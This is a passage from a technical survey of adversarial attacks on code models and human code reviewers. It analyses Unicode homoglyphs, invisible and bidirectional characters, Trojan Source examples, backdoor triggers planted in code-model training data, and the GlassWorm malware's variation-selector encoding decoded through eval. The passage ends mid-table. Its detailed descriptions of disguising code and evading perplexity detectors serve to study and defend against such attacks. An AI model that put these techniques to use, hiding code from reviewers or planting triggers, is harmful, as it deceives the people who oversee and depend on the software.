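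Python converts names to a standard form called NFKC before comparing them, which replaces many decorative characters with ordinary ones. For example, the mathematical letter U+1D5BA becomes a plain `a`, so an attacker can substitute it in a single occurrence of `array` and Python will still recognize the variable. Java does not apply this conversion, so the attacker would have to change every occurrence. The Cyrillic `а` remains a separate letter in both languages.

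NFKC was not designed around appearance, and it conflicts with the confusables list on the 31 characters mentioned in the blog post's title. One is the old long s, `ſ`, which resembles an `f` but is converted to an `s` by NFKC. Python therefore treats `ſum` as the name `sum`, although a reader may see `fum`.

An invisible character in a name is less likely to break a Java program than a Python one. Under the Java Language Specification, compilers disregard certain "ignorable" characters, including U+200C, when comparing names, so inserting U+200C into one occurrence of `array` should leave a Java program working. Python has no such rule, so the same edit produces either a different name or an error. In version 15.0, the Unicode Consortium removed U+200C and the related U+200D from its list of characters recommended for names, and it notes that allowing them in a programming language has security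 consequences.

A language that accepts homoglyphs as separate names creates a more serious risk. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, a proposal to restrict the characters allowed in C++ names, describes a function that appears to set every number in a table to zero. The outer loop counts rows with a Latin `i`, and the inner loop counts columns with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The statement that writes the zero uses the Latin `i` to choose the column, so the program clears only the diagonal. Excluding a comment, three of the function's 187 characters (1.6%) are Cyrillic. C++ accepts the code because both names are valid.

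An attacker could not make exactly the same change in Java, because the unmodified version declares a second Latin `i` inside a loop that already has one, which C++ permits and Java rejects. A comparison of the two languages that translated this function directly would start from a Java program that doesn't compile.

### Experiments in more than one language

No published experiment appears to apply the same percentage budget to equivalent programs in several languages and compare the results. Some studies test robustness in more than one language, but they vary other things.

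*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) tested six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on writing Java, C++ and JavaScript. The experiment changed the request's description, function name, syntax or formatting. After these changes, JavaScript programs tended to have fewer compilation errors and more failed assertions, which occur when a program runs but gives the wrong result. Java and C++ programs showed the opposite pattern.

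This is consistent with how the languages work, since a Java or C++ compiler rejects many mistakes that appear in JavaScript only when the program runs. Success rates based on compilation and on failed tests would therefore favour different languages. However, the study compares kinds of change without matching their sizes across the languages.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning with Perturbed Data* (2026) mainly covers Python, but it also reports preliminary tests on Java and C++, where performance was notably worse. It suggests three possible reasons: models may reason differently about statically typed languages, the Java and C++ prompts lacked a fixed template, and the training data may have contained fewer examples in these languages. The study did not test these explanations separately. Any of them could make a model less robust in Java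 than in Python even if the attacks were the same size.

The LeetCode dataset that Wen and colleagues used would allow a better comparison, because it has solutions to 2,644 problems, each in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. They used only the JavaScript solutions to avoid mixing the effects of different languages. A follow-up could hold the number of changed names constant by renaming the same variable in all four solutions to a problem, and report the percentage of tokens changed in each. A second test that changed the same percentage of tokens in every language would show how much of any difference came from the denominator.

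### Edit distance and the number of places changed

A common scale would let researchers compare attacks without relying on each attack's own percentages. Edit distance is the obvious candidate because anyone can calculate it from the original and changed files without knowing which attack was used. In the 200-character example, the deletion attack has twice the edit distance of the invisible-character attack.

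The percentage still depends on which version of the program is the denominator, as with inserted tokens. The deletion attack's 80 edits are 40% of the original program but only 29% of the changed one. A researcher must also decide whether to count code points, bytes or tokens, since one U+200C is a single code point but three bytes.

Edit distance works less well for changes to the structure or wording of code. The next table shows the edit distance for such changes to the Java version of `add`, and the number of separate places in the text that change.

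| Change | Edit distance | Places changed |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one U+200C into `add` | 1 | 1 |
| Rename `a` to `x` | 2 | 2 |
| Write `b + a` in place of `a + b` | 2 | 2 |
| Remove unnecessary whitespace | 10 | 6 |
| Rename `a` to `firstNumber` | 22 | 2 |

Counting places treats the two renamings alike, although one has eleven times the edit distance of the other, and it gives the same result for both in Python. It is therefore the better scale for comparing a renaming attack across languages.

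The number of places changed is less helpful for comparing attacks. The reordering attack reverses one continuous stretch, so a study could count it as one place however long the stretch is. The invisible-character attack affects the same stretch but inserts characters at 40 separate points.

Neither scale measures what a person can still read. To measure that, Eger and colleagues asked six people to type out the original sentences from texts that VIPER had changed, then calculated the edit distance between the answers and the originals. Even when p was 0.8, people recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, so a changed text could be far from the original in edit distance while the readers' version was close to it.

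### Growth in model tokens

A third scale counts what the model receives. If T(x) is the number of model tokens in a program x, the growth is

g = T(x′) ÷ T(x)

A value of 1 means the token count is unchanged, and 3 means the model receives three times as many tokens. Many character-level attacks increase this value.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, preprint, November 2026) reports a very close relation between this growth and the damage done. Khan and P tested Laya, a family of models that read a text and choose one answer from a list. They made 16 character-level edits to 566 short texts and recorded how many previously correct answers each model lost. Another language model had labelled the texts, which were synthetic, and the tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a customer's message, did not involve source code.

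They measured the relation with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (N(N² − 1))

N is the number of edits, here 16, and dᵢ is the difference between an edit's rank by token growth and its rank by lost answers. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. Khan and P obtained 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93 for three versions of Laya. If there are no ties, 0.95 means that an edit's two ranks typically differ by about one and a half places.

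The next table shows some of the results for one version, which had answered 87.1% of the original texts correctly.

| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width form of every letter | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selector after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes at a level of 30% | 11.8% |
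| Cyrillic look-alikes at a level of 10% | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

Variation selectors and Greek look-alikes both have a nominal level of 30%, but variation selectors did more than four times as much damage. Inserting variation selectors after 30% of the characters did nearly as much damage as replacing every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike. Token growth predicted well which edits did more damage, but the percentage did not. The edits also differ in how hard they are to see. Full-width letters are noticeably wider than normal ones and combining accents add visible marks, although Khan and P state that a reader cannot see any of the edits.

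The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The three versions of Laya share the same encoder, so their coefficients are not independent confirmations. Some of the 16 edits are also the same method at different strengths, and a higher strength naturally produces more tokens and more errors. A rank correlation also does not measure how much damage a given amount of growth causes.

Part of the damage may come from Laya's input limit of 512 model tokens. An edit that triples the length of a text could push its end beyond this limit, and the model would then get answers wrong because it never received the whole text. A current language model that can read an entire code repository would not have this problem with a short function. Reporting how many texts exceeded the limit would show whether it matters.

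Khan and P's own results include an exception to the pattern. The model lost 17% of its correct answers when 100 words of irrelevant text were added after the message, and 16% when 300 words were added, even though the longer text must have produced far more tokens. Tokens that break up the original words, or come between them, seem to be more harmful than the same number of tokens placed at the end.

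Zhuo and colleagues' results also suggest that token growth is an incomplete measure, because it doesn't capture how easily a model can recognize and disregard the added tokens. Qwen3-30B lost little performance when they split problems into single letters, and it did far better with one repeated variation selector than with a random mixture.

Renaming attacks may produce almost no token growth. Replacing `pos` with `idx` could leave the token count unchanged if the tokenizer has a single token for each name, although a model that relies on names might change its answer. Token growth also depends on the tokenizer, so the same changed file can have a growth of 1.2 for one model and 2 for another. Researchers comparing models by token growth must therefore calculate it separately for each one. They can usually do this even with closed models, because commercial services report how many tokens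 each request used.

To test whether the relation holds for code, researchers could repeat the 16 edits on programs of different lengths, keeping every input well within the model's limit. They would also need to compare edits with the same edit distance but different token growth. If the damage still followed token growth, then token growth would help predict damage beyond what the number of characters changed can predict.

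## What human readers notice

A perturbation budget is a proxy for human judgement, so researchers can test it by showing altered programs to people. Several groups have done this, but they asked different questions, so their results measure different things.

### Four ways to test readers

A researcher could use any of these designs to test whether people notice a change such as the attacker's renaming of `array` to `ttypes` in the Java sorting method.

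- In a spotting test, the researcher mixes altered programs with originals and asks readers which ones someone has altered.
- In a naturalness rating, readers see the altered program alone and score how natural it looks. This tests plausibility. A reader might give `ttypes` a low score without suspecting that the name was ever different.
- In a pair comparison, readers see the original and the altered program side by side. Almost anyone would see that `array` has changed, so researchers usually ask how similar or natural the new version is, not whether it differs.
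- In a blind review, readers do an ordinary code review and hear nothing about an attack. The researcher records whether they object to the altered lines.

Blind review comes closest to the conditions an attacker faces. Unlike the other designs, it can also capture cases where a reviewer's correction removes the perturbation even though the reviewer never suspected an attack. For example, a reviewer might ask for a better name than `ttypes` simply because the name is poor.

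A test of whether readers can spot altered programs needs both the hit rate H, the share of altered programs that readers flag, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of originals that they flag by mistake. Readers who flag everything have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so they have not distinguished altered programs from originals.

### CodeAttack's mixed set

Jha and Reddy shuffled 50 original and altered samples of Java and C# code. Three people who knew both languages classified each sample as original or adversarial, and on average they judged 72.1% of the samples to be original.

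It is tempting to conclude that 72.1% of CodeAttack's programs fooled the annotators, but the figure includes the originals. If q is the share of the samples that were altered, then

share judged original = (1 − q)(1 − F) + q(1 − H)

The description of the test gives no values for q, H or F. If half the samples were altered, all of these combinations would produce 72.1%:

| Originals flagged by mistake (F) | Altered programs flagged (H) |
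|---|---|
| 0% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 45.8% |
| 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 40% | 15.8% |

If the annotators never flagged an original program as altered, they would have caught more than half of the altered ones. If they flagged 27.9% of both altered and original programs, they could not tell the two apart. The share of samples judged original also depends on how many were altered. Readers who made no mistakes would judge 50% of the samples original if half were altered, and 80% if a fifth were.

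Careful readers could have used CodeAttack's frequent syntax errors as a clue, but the annotators were told to judge the code in its natural channel. A real reviewer could also use a compiler to find these errors.

The same annotators rated how well they understood the altered programs, and the average was 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reader can understand a program and also notice the change. For example, a C# programmer can easily understand `citizenship string GetFullMessage()`, a line altered by TextFooler, but will still see that the first word is wrong.

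Finally, the annotators compared altered programs with their originals and scored the consistency of each pair from 0 to 1. The average was 0.71. Jha and Reddy give no comparable score for TextFooler or BERT-Attack, so it is hard to say whether 0.71 is good.

### Altered words in prose

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a much larger study of ordinary text, does report a detection rate. In it, 378 people assessed more than 3,000 texts, some original and the rest produced by nine attacks that change words. They recognized 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered and identified 52.38% of the words that the attacks had changed. To interpret the 60.3%, one also needs to know how often people suspected the original texts.

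*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* separates two requirements, validity and naturalness, that cannot be checked by counting words. An adversarial text is valid if people see the same relevant meaning in it as in the original, such as the same opinion of a film, and natural if people think a person wrote it. According to the paper, most earlier work on these attacks had neglected human perception.

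The percentages may not apply to code. Programmers are used to abbreviated and clumsy names, so they could tolerate an odd identifier more readily than readers of prose tolerate an odd word. They are probably less tolerant of a changed keyword, because a programming language has only a few dozen keywords and its users know most of them by sight.

### Searching for planted triggers

Some of the most detailed results on code come from research on data poisoning. A poisoning attack plants altered programs in a model's training data so that the model learns to give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever a program contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. CodeAttack alters a program only after the model has been trained, but both kinds of attacker have reason to worry about people who inspect the code.

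*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 20 people with a background in computer science look for the poisoned samples. One group of ten had learned about planted triggers in computer vision, and the other about triggers in language processing. Each person examined 450 samples, 50 for each of nine triggers, and a majority vote within each group decided whether a sample counted as poisoned.

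Six of the triggers rewrote code in an equivalent but unusual style, like changing `i++` to `i+=1`. The other three were dead code, a fixed string added to a name (such as `_rb`), and names that the AFRAIDOOR attack chose to fit the surrounding program.

The researchers scored the groups with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged samples that really were poisoned, with the hit rate H:

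F1 = 2PH ÷ (P + H)

The score is 1 if a group finds every poisoned sample without a false alarm.

| Trigger | F1, vision group | F1, language group |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Names chosen by AFRAIDOOR | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Fixed addition to a name | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Equivalent rewrites | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The paper gives the number of poisoned samples in each set of 50 as both 25% and 10, but 10 would be 20%. The true number was probably 12, because the published hit rates are all multiples of one twelfth (0.42 is 5/12 and 0.92 is 11/12). If so, the vision group flagged 14 samples in the dead-code set, 11 of them poisoned, and about 14 in each set of rewrites, 5 of them poisoned. Picking 14 samples at random would find about 3.4 of the 12 and score 0.26, so the rewrites were hard to find, but the group still did better than chance.

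The same reconstruction gives 13 or 14 flagged samples for every kind of trigger. The participants may therefore have known roughly how many to look for, which a real reviewer would not know. They also saw many samples with the same trigger together, which makes the pattern easier to spot.

Majority voting also exaggerates the gap between obvious and subtle triggers. Suppose that a sample needs six votes out of ten and that people judge independently. If each person has an 80% chance of flagging a poisoned sample, the group will flag it 97% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the group will flag it only 17% of the time. In a software project, one suspicious reviewer may be enough to hold up a change, and with two reviewers at 40% each, the chance that at least one objects is 64%.

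### How ratings vary between studies

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, which introduced ALERT, includes a user study comparing attacks that all rename variables. Four programmers who were not authors of the paper judged examples based on 100 code snippets. They consistently found ALERT's versions natural and those of MHM, which searches by random sampling, unnatural. ALERT selects names that suit the context, whereas MHM does not account for naturalness.

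*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) introduced CODA, which borrows structures and names from programs whose correct answer differs from that of the program under attack. Four experienced programmers rated 450 pairs of code snippets for naturalness. Examples from CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.50, while those from CARROT averaged 2.94. In CARROT, a change counts as small if it preserves the program's behaviour, but the low rating suggests that readers use a different standard.

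CODA did less well in the study of Strike, the attack from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. Strike rewrites and reorders code, inserts dead code and renames identifiers. The study compared it with CODA, ALERT and two other attacks in 11 combinations of attack and task. For each combination, the researchers took ten successful adversarial programs against each of three models, for a total of 330 pairs of original and altered code.

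Twelve people each rated all 330 pairs on two five-point scales, one for naturalness in context and one for similarity to the original. All had at least a master's degree in computer science and more than five years of programming experience, and none was an author. The researchers hid the attack names and shuffled the order.

Strike scored high on naturalness and about as high on similarity as the renaming attacks ALERT and BeamAttack. CODA scored lower on both scales, probably because its borrowed blocks disrupted the code's flow and indentation. The paper plots the average ratings and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679 for agreement between raters. This coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported value is just above 0.667, which Krippendorff treated as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so small differences between attacks deserve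 little weight.

CODA matched ALERT in one study and scored lower in another. The studies used different programs and raters, but the other attacks in each comparison may also have affected the ratings, because people tend to rate an item relative to the others they see. CODA's borrowed code could look better next to CARROT's insertions than next to lines that a language model wrote for the specific program.

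The researchers who ran each of these studies had also developed one of the attacks being compared, and that attack came first or close to first every time. Hiding the attacks' names prevents raters from deliberately favouring one, but the researchers still choose the competing attacks, the programs and the questions.

### Large changes that look ordinary

Other evidence shows that an attacker can change much of a program without making it look strange. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested models that identify a program's author from its style. They had GPT-4 disguise LeetCode solutions with 28 kinds of transformation, and kept the 35,498 of 114,016 attempts that passed LeetCode's tests and followed the instructions.

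One author rated a sample of 370 altered programs as plausible, moderately plausible or not plausible. Four doctoral students divided up the programs and rated them independently, agreeing with the author 90% to 97% of the time. The raters settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 96.57% of the programs with added print or log statements plausible and the rest moderately plausible. They judged all the programs with other kinds of transformation plausible.

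These figures are probably somewhat generous. The raters judged only altered programs, so the study can't show how often they would call genuine human code implausible. One rater also helped design the attack.

Still, the result is informative because Dipongkor and colleagues also measured the size of the changes:

size = (lines added + lines modified + lines deleted) ÷ lines in the original

The group of transformations that remove comments or unused code, or add print statements, changed the largest share of lines and fooled the models most often. Yet nearly all of the resulting programs looked plausible. For example, removing ten lines of comments from a 40-line function changes 25% of its lines but leaves code that looks normal. The few programs with added print statements that raters marked down typically had too many of them, such as more than five.

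### Reviewing without a warning

None of these studies of code tested people as ordinary reviewers. The participants knew they were there to classify or rate programs, and the earlier experiment with phone screenshots showed how much an instruction can affect what people notice.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* cites the closest evidence from real reviews, which is the share of Eclipse and Mozilla patches that failed over names or conventions. The reviewers were not looking for attacks, but their objections would also apply to a name like `ttypes`. The share does not measure how many badly named variables the reviewers accepted.

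Attacks are also much rarer in real projects than in experiments. Suppose that one program in 1,000 is adversarial and that a reviewer performs as the vision group appears to have done on the equivalent rewrites, with a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. In every 1,000 programs, the reviewer would flag about 237 harmless ones and still have a 58% chance of missing the adversarial one. Precision would fall from 0.36 in the experiment to below 0.002. In practice, a reviewer would soon become less suspicious, which would reduce both false alarms and hits.

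A more realistic study could place a few altered patches among many ordinary ones and ask reviewers for a normal review, without mentioning an attack. A second group would receive the original version of each altered patch. How often the first group objected to the altered lines would give a hit rate, and how often the second group objected to the same lines in the originals would give a false-alarm rate. The researchers could ask afterwards whether anything had seemed suspicious.

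### One odd word and thousands of invisible characters

The examples in this table set the measured size of a change against what a reader sees.

| Change | Measured size | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| `public` becomes `citizenship` in a C# function | 1 token | An English word in place of a keyword |
| U+200C after every character of a 2,000-character program | 2,000 characters (100%) | Nothing, if the software hides the character |
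| `byte` becomes `bytes` | 1 character | One extra letter |
| Ten comment lines disappear from a 40-line function | 25% of the lines | Ordinary code with no comments |

Replacing one token changes about 2% of a typical C# function in CodeAttack's translation data. A 5% budget would allow an obvious English word like `citizenship` but forbid the invisible characters.

The studies with human readers tested visible changes, so the claim about invisible characters rests on a different argument. If the two versions produce exactly the same image, readers who have only the image must flag both equally often (H = F). A researcher doesn't need a survey to establish this, but still has to check that the images match. People who can search the file, or whose editor displays a warning, have information beyond the image.

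A short visible change can be obvious to a human reader and still escape an automatic check. In *DRAINCODE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in code that a language model retrieves as background material. The triggers made the model write far more code than necessary, which wasted time and electricity. One trigger was a comment containing the words "avec CallTEST six timeRECT", which a programmer would surely find odd.

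Wang and colleagues asked three programmers to rate the readability of the code that the model wrote, not the code with the trigger. The average score was 4.19 with the attack and 4.20 without it on one dataset, and 4.17 and 4.20 on the other. These scores show that the output stayed readable, but not whether anyone would have noticed the comment.

A detector based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, also did poorly at finding the triggers, with F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.33. The reason is probably averaging. The surprise of a single token is

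s = −log₂ p(token | preceding text)

and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. Suppose a block of code has 500 tokens with a surprise of 1 each, and therefore a perplexity of 2. If ten of them become nonsense with a surprise of 12, the average rises only to 1.22 and the perplexity to about 2.3, which is well within the normal variation between programs. A human reader is more likely to react to the ten strange tokens than to the average. The highest surprise in a program might therefore be a better guide to what people notice, but this would need testing with readers.

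### Whether a budget works within one kind of attack

One could still defend numerical budgets as a way to compare visible attacks of the same kind. Invisible characters and English words may need separate scales, but renaming two variables should be less noticeable than renaming eight.

The evidence only partly supports this defence. `citizenship` and `bytes` are both single-token substitutions, but they are not equally noticeable. When Jha and Reddy attacked CodeBERT on translation, TextFooler changed an average of 1.74 tokens and CodeAttack 1.68. Under a token budget, these attacks would be nearly identical, although TextFooler tends to replace keywords with ordinary English words and CodeAttack usually does not.

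Renaming attacks show the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, successful ALERT attacks changed slightly more names than successful MHM attacks, but the raters in ALERT's user study found ALERT's programs natural and MHM's unnatural. The two studies used different samples, so this is indirect evidence, but ranking the attacks by the number of names changed would have put them in the wrong order. Among the planted triggers, names that AFRAIDOOR fitted to the program were easier to find than a fixed addition to an existing name. Ye and colleagues observe that the fitted names were sometimes incongruous.

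The print statements in Dipongkor and colleagues' study are better evidence for the defence. The edit stayed much the same and only the number of statements varied, and the programs that looked artificial were the ones with too many.

The Strike study offers some support for similarity scores, another kind of numerical limit. It measured the cosine similarity between each altered program and its original, and CODA came last on this measure as well as in the human ratings.

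| Attack | Similarity, clone detection | Similarity, vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 98.36% | not tested |
| Strike | 96.80% | 97.38% |
| ALERT | 96.45% | 97.67% |
| ITGen | 95.54% | not tested |
| CODA | 94.05% | 93.40% |

Clone detection means deciding whether two programs do the same job. ITGen is another renaming attack. The scores could help rank these attacks, but a threshold would need to be very strict to separate them. The average program from each of the five attacks would pass a threshold of 0.5, like CodeAttack's. The agreement at the bottom of the ranking is also less impressive because CODA's own raters had placed CODA level with ALERT.

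A count is therefore most useful for comparing different amounts of the same attack, with the new names or statements coming from the same source. Researchers could test this by having ALERT rename one, two, four and eight variables in the same programs and measuring H − F each time. If the difference rose steadily, a budget of four names would correspond to a known chance of detection for that attack. Repeating the test with MHM and comparing the two attacks at the same number of names would measure how much the choice of names matters.

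## How review tools change what is perceptible

Whether an invisible character stays hidden depends on the reviewer's software. Reviewers read code in editors and in diff views, which mark the changes between the old and new versions of a file, and they may also see compiler messages. A change that goes unnoticed in one of these can trigger a warning in another.

*Detecting malicious unicode* (2025), published by curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, describes a test on the program's developers. Their colleague James Fuller submitted a clean-up of some scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike Unicode character. No reviewer or automatic check flagged the change. The reviewers did not know about the test, so it comes close to a blind review, but a single case can't give a detection rate.

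In a reproduction that swapped a Latin `g` for an Armenian letter, GitHub's diff view marked the text as different, but a reader could not see what had changed. Gitea, another code-hosting system, highlighted the unusual letter.

### Trojan Source

Fuller's change was harmless, but Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* describes how an attacker can make reviewers see one program while the compiler compiles another. They disclosed the method in 2021 and published the full paper in 2023. It relies on bidirectional control characters, which software needs to mix left-to-right text such as English with right-to-left text such as Hebrew. U+202E reverses the display order of the text after it. U+2066 starts an isolate, a block that keeps its own left-to-right order but moves as a unit, and U+2069 ends it.

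Most compilers reject control characters in the middle of code but accept almost anything inside comments and strings. The display rules apply to whole lines, regardless of where a comment or string ends. An attacker can therefore rearrange how an entire line looks by putting control characters inside a comment.

Here is a line from one of the C examples, first as stored and then as displayed:

```c
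/*⟨U+202E⟩ } ⟨U+2066⟩if (isAdmin)⟨U+2069⟩ ⟨U+2066⟩ begin admins only */
/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

The closing brace comes first in the file after U+202E, so it appears furthest to the right, and the display mirrors it into an opening brace. The isolate containing `if (isAdmin)` appears to its left, and the last isolate, which contains the comment's words and the end-of-comment mark, appears further left. The reviewer sees a comment followed by a check that the user is an administrator. The compiler treats the whole line as a comment, so the program prints "You are an admin." for everyone. A similar line further down displays the matching closing brace, which is also inside a comment.

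A few characters are enough because each one can move all the text between it and the end of the line. The next table covers three C examples that Red Hat (2022) printed with their hidden characters visible.

| Technique | What the reviewer sees | What the compiler reads | Control characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early return | A comment that mentions `return 0` | A `return` statement that ends the program early | 1 |
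| Stretched string | A comparison with `"user"`, then a comment | A comparison with a longer string that includes the "comment" | 4 |
| Commenting-out | A check for administrator rights | No check | 6 |

The six control characters make up about 3% of the commenting-out program, which has roughly 210 characters. An edit distance from the unmodified version would also count the text that moved, but neither number measures the loss of the security check.

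### Results across languages and editors

Boucher and Anderson wrote test programs in 12 languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity. The code displayed on the screen appeared to print nothing, but each program printed the administrator message when run. Some disguises were imperfect. In C, for example, an early return needs a comment that ends in `/*/` instead of the usual `*/`, because `*/` would look like `/*` when reversed. Solidity's compiler already rejected some control characters, but not the ones that create isolates, so the attack still worked.

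The display varied much more than the compilers did. These are results for some of the tools, from October 2021:

| Tool | How it displayed the attack |
|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code, Atom | As the attacker intended, on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu |
| Eclipse | As intended on macOS and Ubuntu, garbled on Windows |
| Emacs | As intended on Windows and Ubuntu, with underscores on macOS |
| Sublime Text | In stored order |
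| IntelliJ | With the control characters visible |
| Vim | With code numbers on macOS and Ubuntu, garbled on Windows |
| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | As intended in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, in the wrong order in Safari |

A change to an Eclipse project could thus meet the identical-rendering standard for a reviewer on a Mac but not for a colleague on Windows. Syntax highlighting sometimes gave another clue, because it colours comments differently from code. Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to overlook this clue but did not test that with readers.

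They also defined two functions called `sayHello`, one of them with a Cyrillic letter in place of the `H`. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages, and nearly every editor displayed the two names alike. Rust's compiler accepted the program but warned about the confusable letters.

### Deceiving the reviewer or the model

The attacks on models in earlier sections and Trojan Source both separate what a person sees from what software processes, but they have different aims. Let x be the honest program, x′ the altered one, R what the screen shows and F what the program does. An invisible attack on a model M with the correct verdict y aims for

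M(x′) ≠ y, with R(x′) = R(x) and, ideally, F(x′) = F(x)

whereas Trojan Source aims for

F(x′) ≠ F(x), with R(x′) = R(x)

The first attack requires functional equivalence, which would defeat the purpose of the second. The model's position also differs, because a language model receives the characters in stored order, as a compiler does. It might therefore detect that the administrator check is inside a comment when a human reviewer cannot.

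Character budgets suit attacks on models better than Trojan Source, where one character can cause the rest of a function to be skipped, so a budget would exclude almost no attacks of interest. The useful limit for Trojan Source is on the visible difference, which should be zero in the tools that the targeted reviewers use. The number of control characters matters mainly for avoiding automatic scanners, and it makes no difference if the scanner rejects every such character.

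### How the projects responded

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and gave developers 99 days to prepare. Nine of the 19 organizations they contacted committed to releasing a fix.

According to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), version 1.56.1 of the Rust compiler, released on 1 November, refuses by default to compile files with bidirectional control characters in comments or strings. Programmers who need one of these characters can write its code number as an escape sequence instead. The group also searched every package version published in Rust's public registry up to 17 October and found the characters in only five packages, none of them for malicious reasons. Debian's status page for the vulnerability, *CVE-2021-42574*, lists Rust 1.63, 1.85 and 1.86 as fixed, and version 1.48, in an older release of the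 Linux distribution, as still vulnerable.

GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, issues a warning but still compiles the program. According to GCC's *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters [CVE-2021-42574]* (2021), the developers added the warning to their working version on 17 November, and it reached users in GCC 12 the following year. The message accompanying the patch to *libcpp*, the part of GCC that first reads the text, describes the problem as "not a compiler bug".

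By default, GCC warns only about control characters that lack a matching closing character within the same comment or string. This stops Trojan Source because the reordering can't affect the surrounding code if every control character is closed. But an attacker trying to mislead a model could close every control character and still reorder words within a comment without triggering the default warning. A stricter setting reports all control characters, closed or not.

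A Red Hat developer also tried to add a warning about homoglyphs but left it out of GCC 12 because it was unclear when the compiler should warn. Many one-letter names have look-alikes, so comparing every name in a program with every other, including those in imported files, could produce constant warnings, but checking only names used in the same part of the program might miss attacks.

Other projects left the job to other tools. The developers of LLVM, which includes another C compiler, put checks in a separate code-checking program to avoid slowing compilation. The Java team regarded the attack as a problem for code editors.

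On 31 October 2021, the day before the public disclosure, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a notice on files containing such text. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a notice for hidden Unicode text in general, noting that software, "especially … AI", may interpret such text differently from how it appears. Neither notice covers the Armenian letter in curl's example, because it is neither hidden nor bidirectional. GitHub replied to curl's May 2025 complaint on the day it was published, saying it was working on a fix.

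Review tools can also miss invisible variable names, which JavaScript allows because it accepts some characters with no visible glyph as names. Müller, writing for the code-comparison tool SemanticDiff, describes a line that looks like the comparison `password === "bar"` but has an invisible name after each of the first two equals signs, so it actually assigns "bar" to `password`. None of the code-hosting sites in his test showed a warning.

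### GlassWorm

Criminals have since used invisible characters in real attacks. In October 2025, Koi Security reported that extensions for Visual Studio Code contained malware, which it called GlassWorm, that could steal passwords and empty cryptocurrency wallets. According to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*, the attackers had compromised seven extensions on Open VSX, a public registry. Koi found the malware because its monitoring system detected unusual behaviour in one of them, not because a reviewer noticed something in the code.

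Koi and the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, disagree about the extent of the damage. Koi described a self-spreading worm with about 35,800 downloads. In *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the foundation replied that the malware stole credentials an attacker could use to spread it, but did not spread on its own, and that bots accounted for part of the download count. The foundation considered the incident closed on 21 October.

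The technique returned in March 2026. Makari explains in *Glassworm Is Back* (2026) how it hides a program in what looks like an empty string. Computers store text as bytes with values from 0 to 255, so each of the 256 variation selectors can stand for one value. For example, the letter `a` has the value 97, which the attackers write as U+E0151. A short decoder turns the selectors back into text and passes it to `eval`, a JavaScript command that runs text as code.

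A hidden script of 1,000 ordinary characters adds 1,000 invisible characters and about 4,000 bytes to a file, but the screen shows only an empty pair of quotation marks.

The decoder itself is visible, however, and a reviewer who saw `eval` next to an empty string would have good reason to object. Makari also searched GitHub for the decoder's text and found at least 151 affected repositories, most or all of them apparently compromised between 3 and 9 March. The attackers had surrounded the decoder with believable bug fixes and documentation changes, so they needed the visible part to look plausible and the rest to leave the rendered code unchanged.

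Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* reports that by 16 March the attackers had also infected two previously clean packages that together had roughly 135,000 monthly downloads.

Makari states that virtually every editor, terminal and review site displays the hidden characters as nothing. This claim needs an independent test, because his employer, Aikido, sells a scanner for them and GitHub recommends Visual Studio Code for highlighting hidden characters by default. *vim does not display unicode variation selectors* (Iñiguez Goia, 2026), a report from January, confirms the claim for Vim. In a later discussion, Vim's *Add mitigations for attacks that use unicode steganography*, a developer explained that the editor treats these selectors as having no width. Vim was among the safer editors against Trojan Source because it displayed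 bidirectional control characters as code numbers, but reviewers who chose it for that reason would have had no protection against GlassWorm's hidden text.

### The size of a change after cleaning

Some systems clean text before a model reads it. If C stands for the cleaning step, the change that reaches the model has the size

d(C(x), C(x′))

which can be much smaller than the size d(x, x′) that a study reports. One form of cleaning removes invisible and control characters. Another is Unicode normalization, which converts different encodings of equivalent text to one standard form. The form called NFC merges a letter and a separate accent into a single accented character where one exists. NFKC, the form that Python applies to names, also turns full-width letters into ordinary ones.

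The first four rows below use the earlier 200-character program with a budget of 20%. The fifth converts 40 of that program's letters to full-width form, and the last renames `pos` to `idx` in the `wrap` method. All values are edit distances from the original.

| Change | Before cleaning | After removing invisible and control characters | After NFKC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
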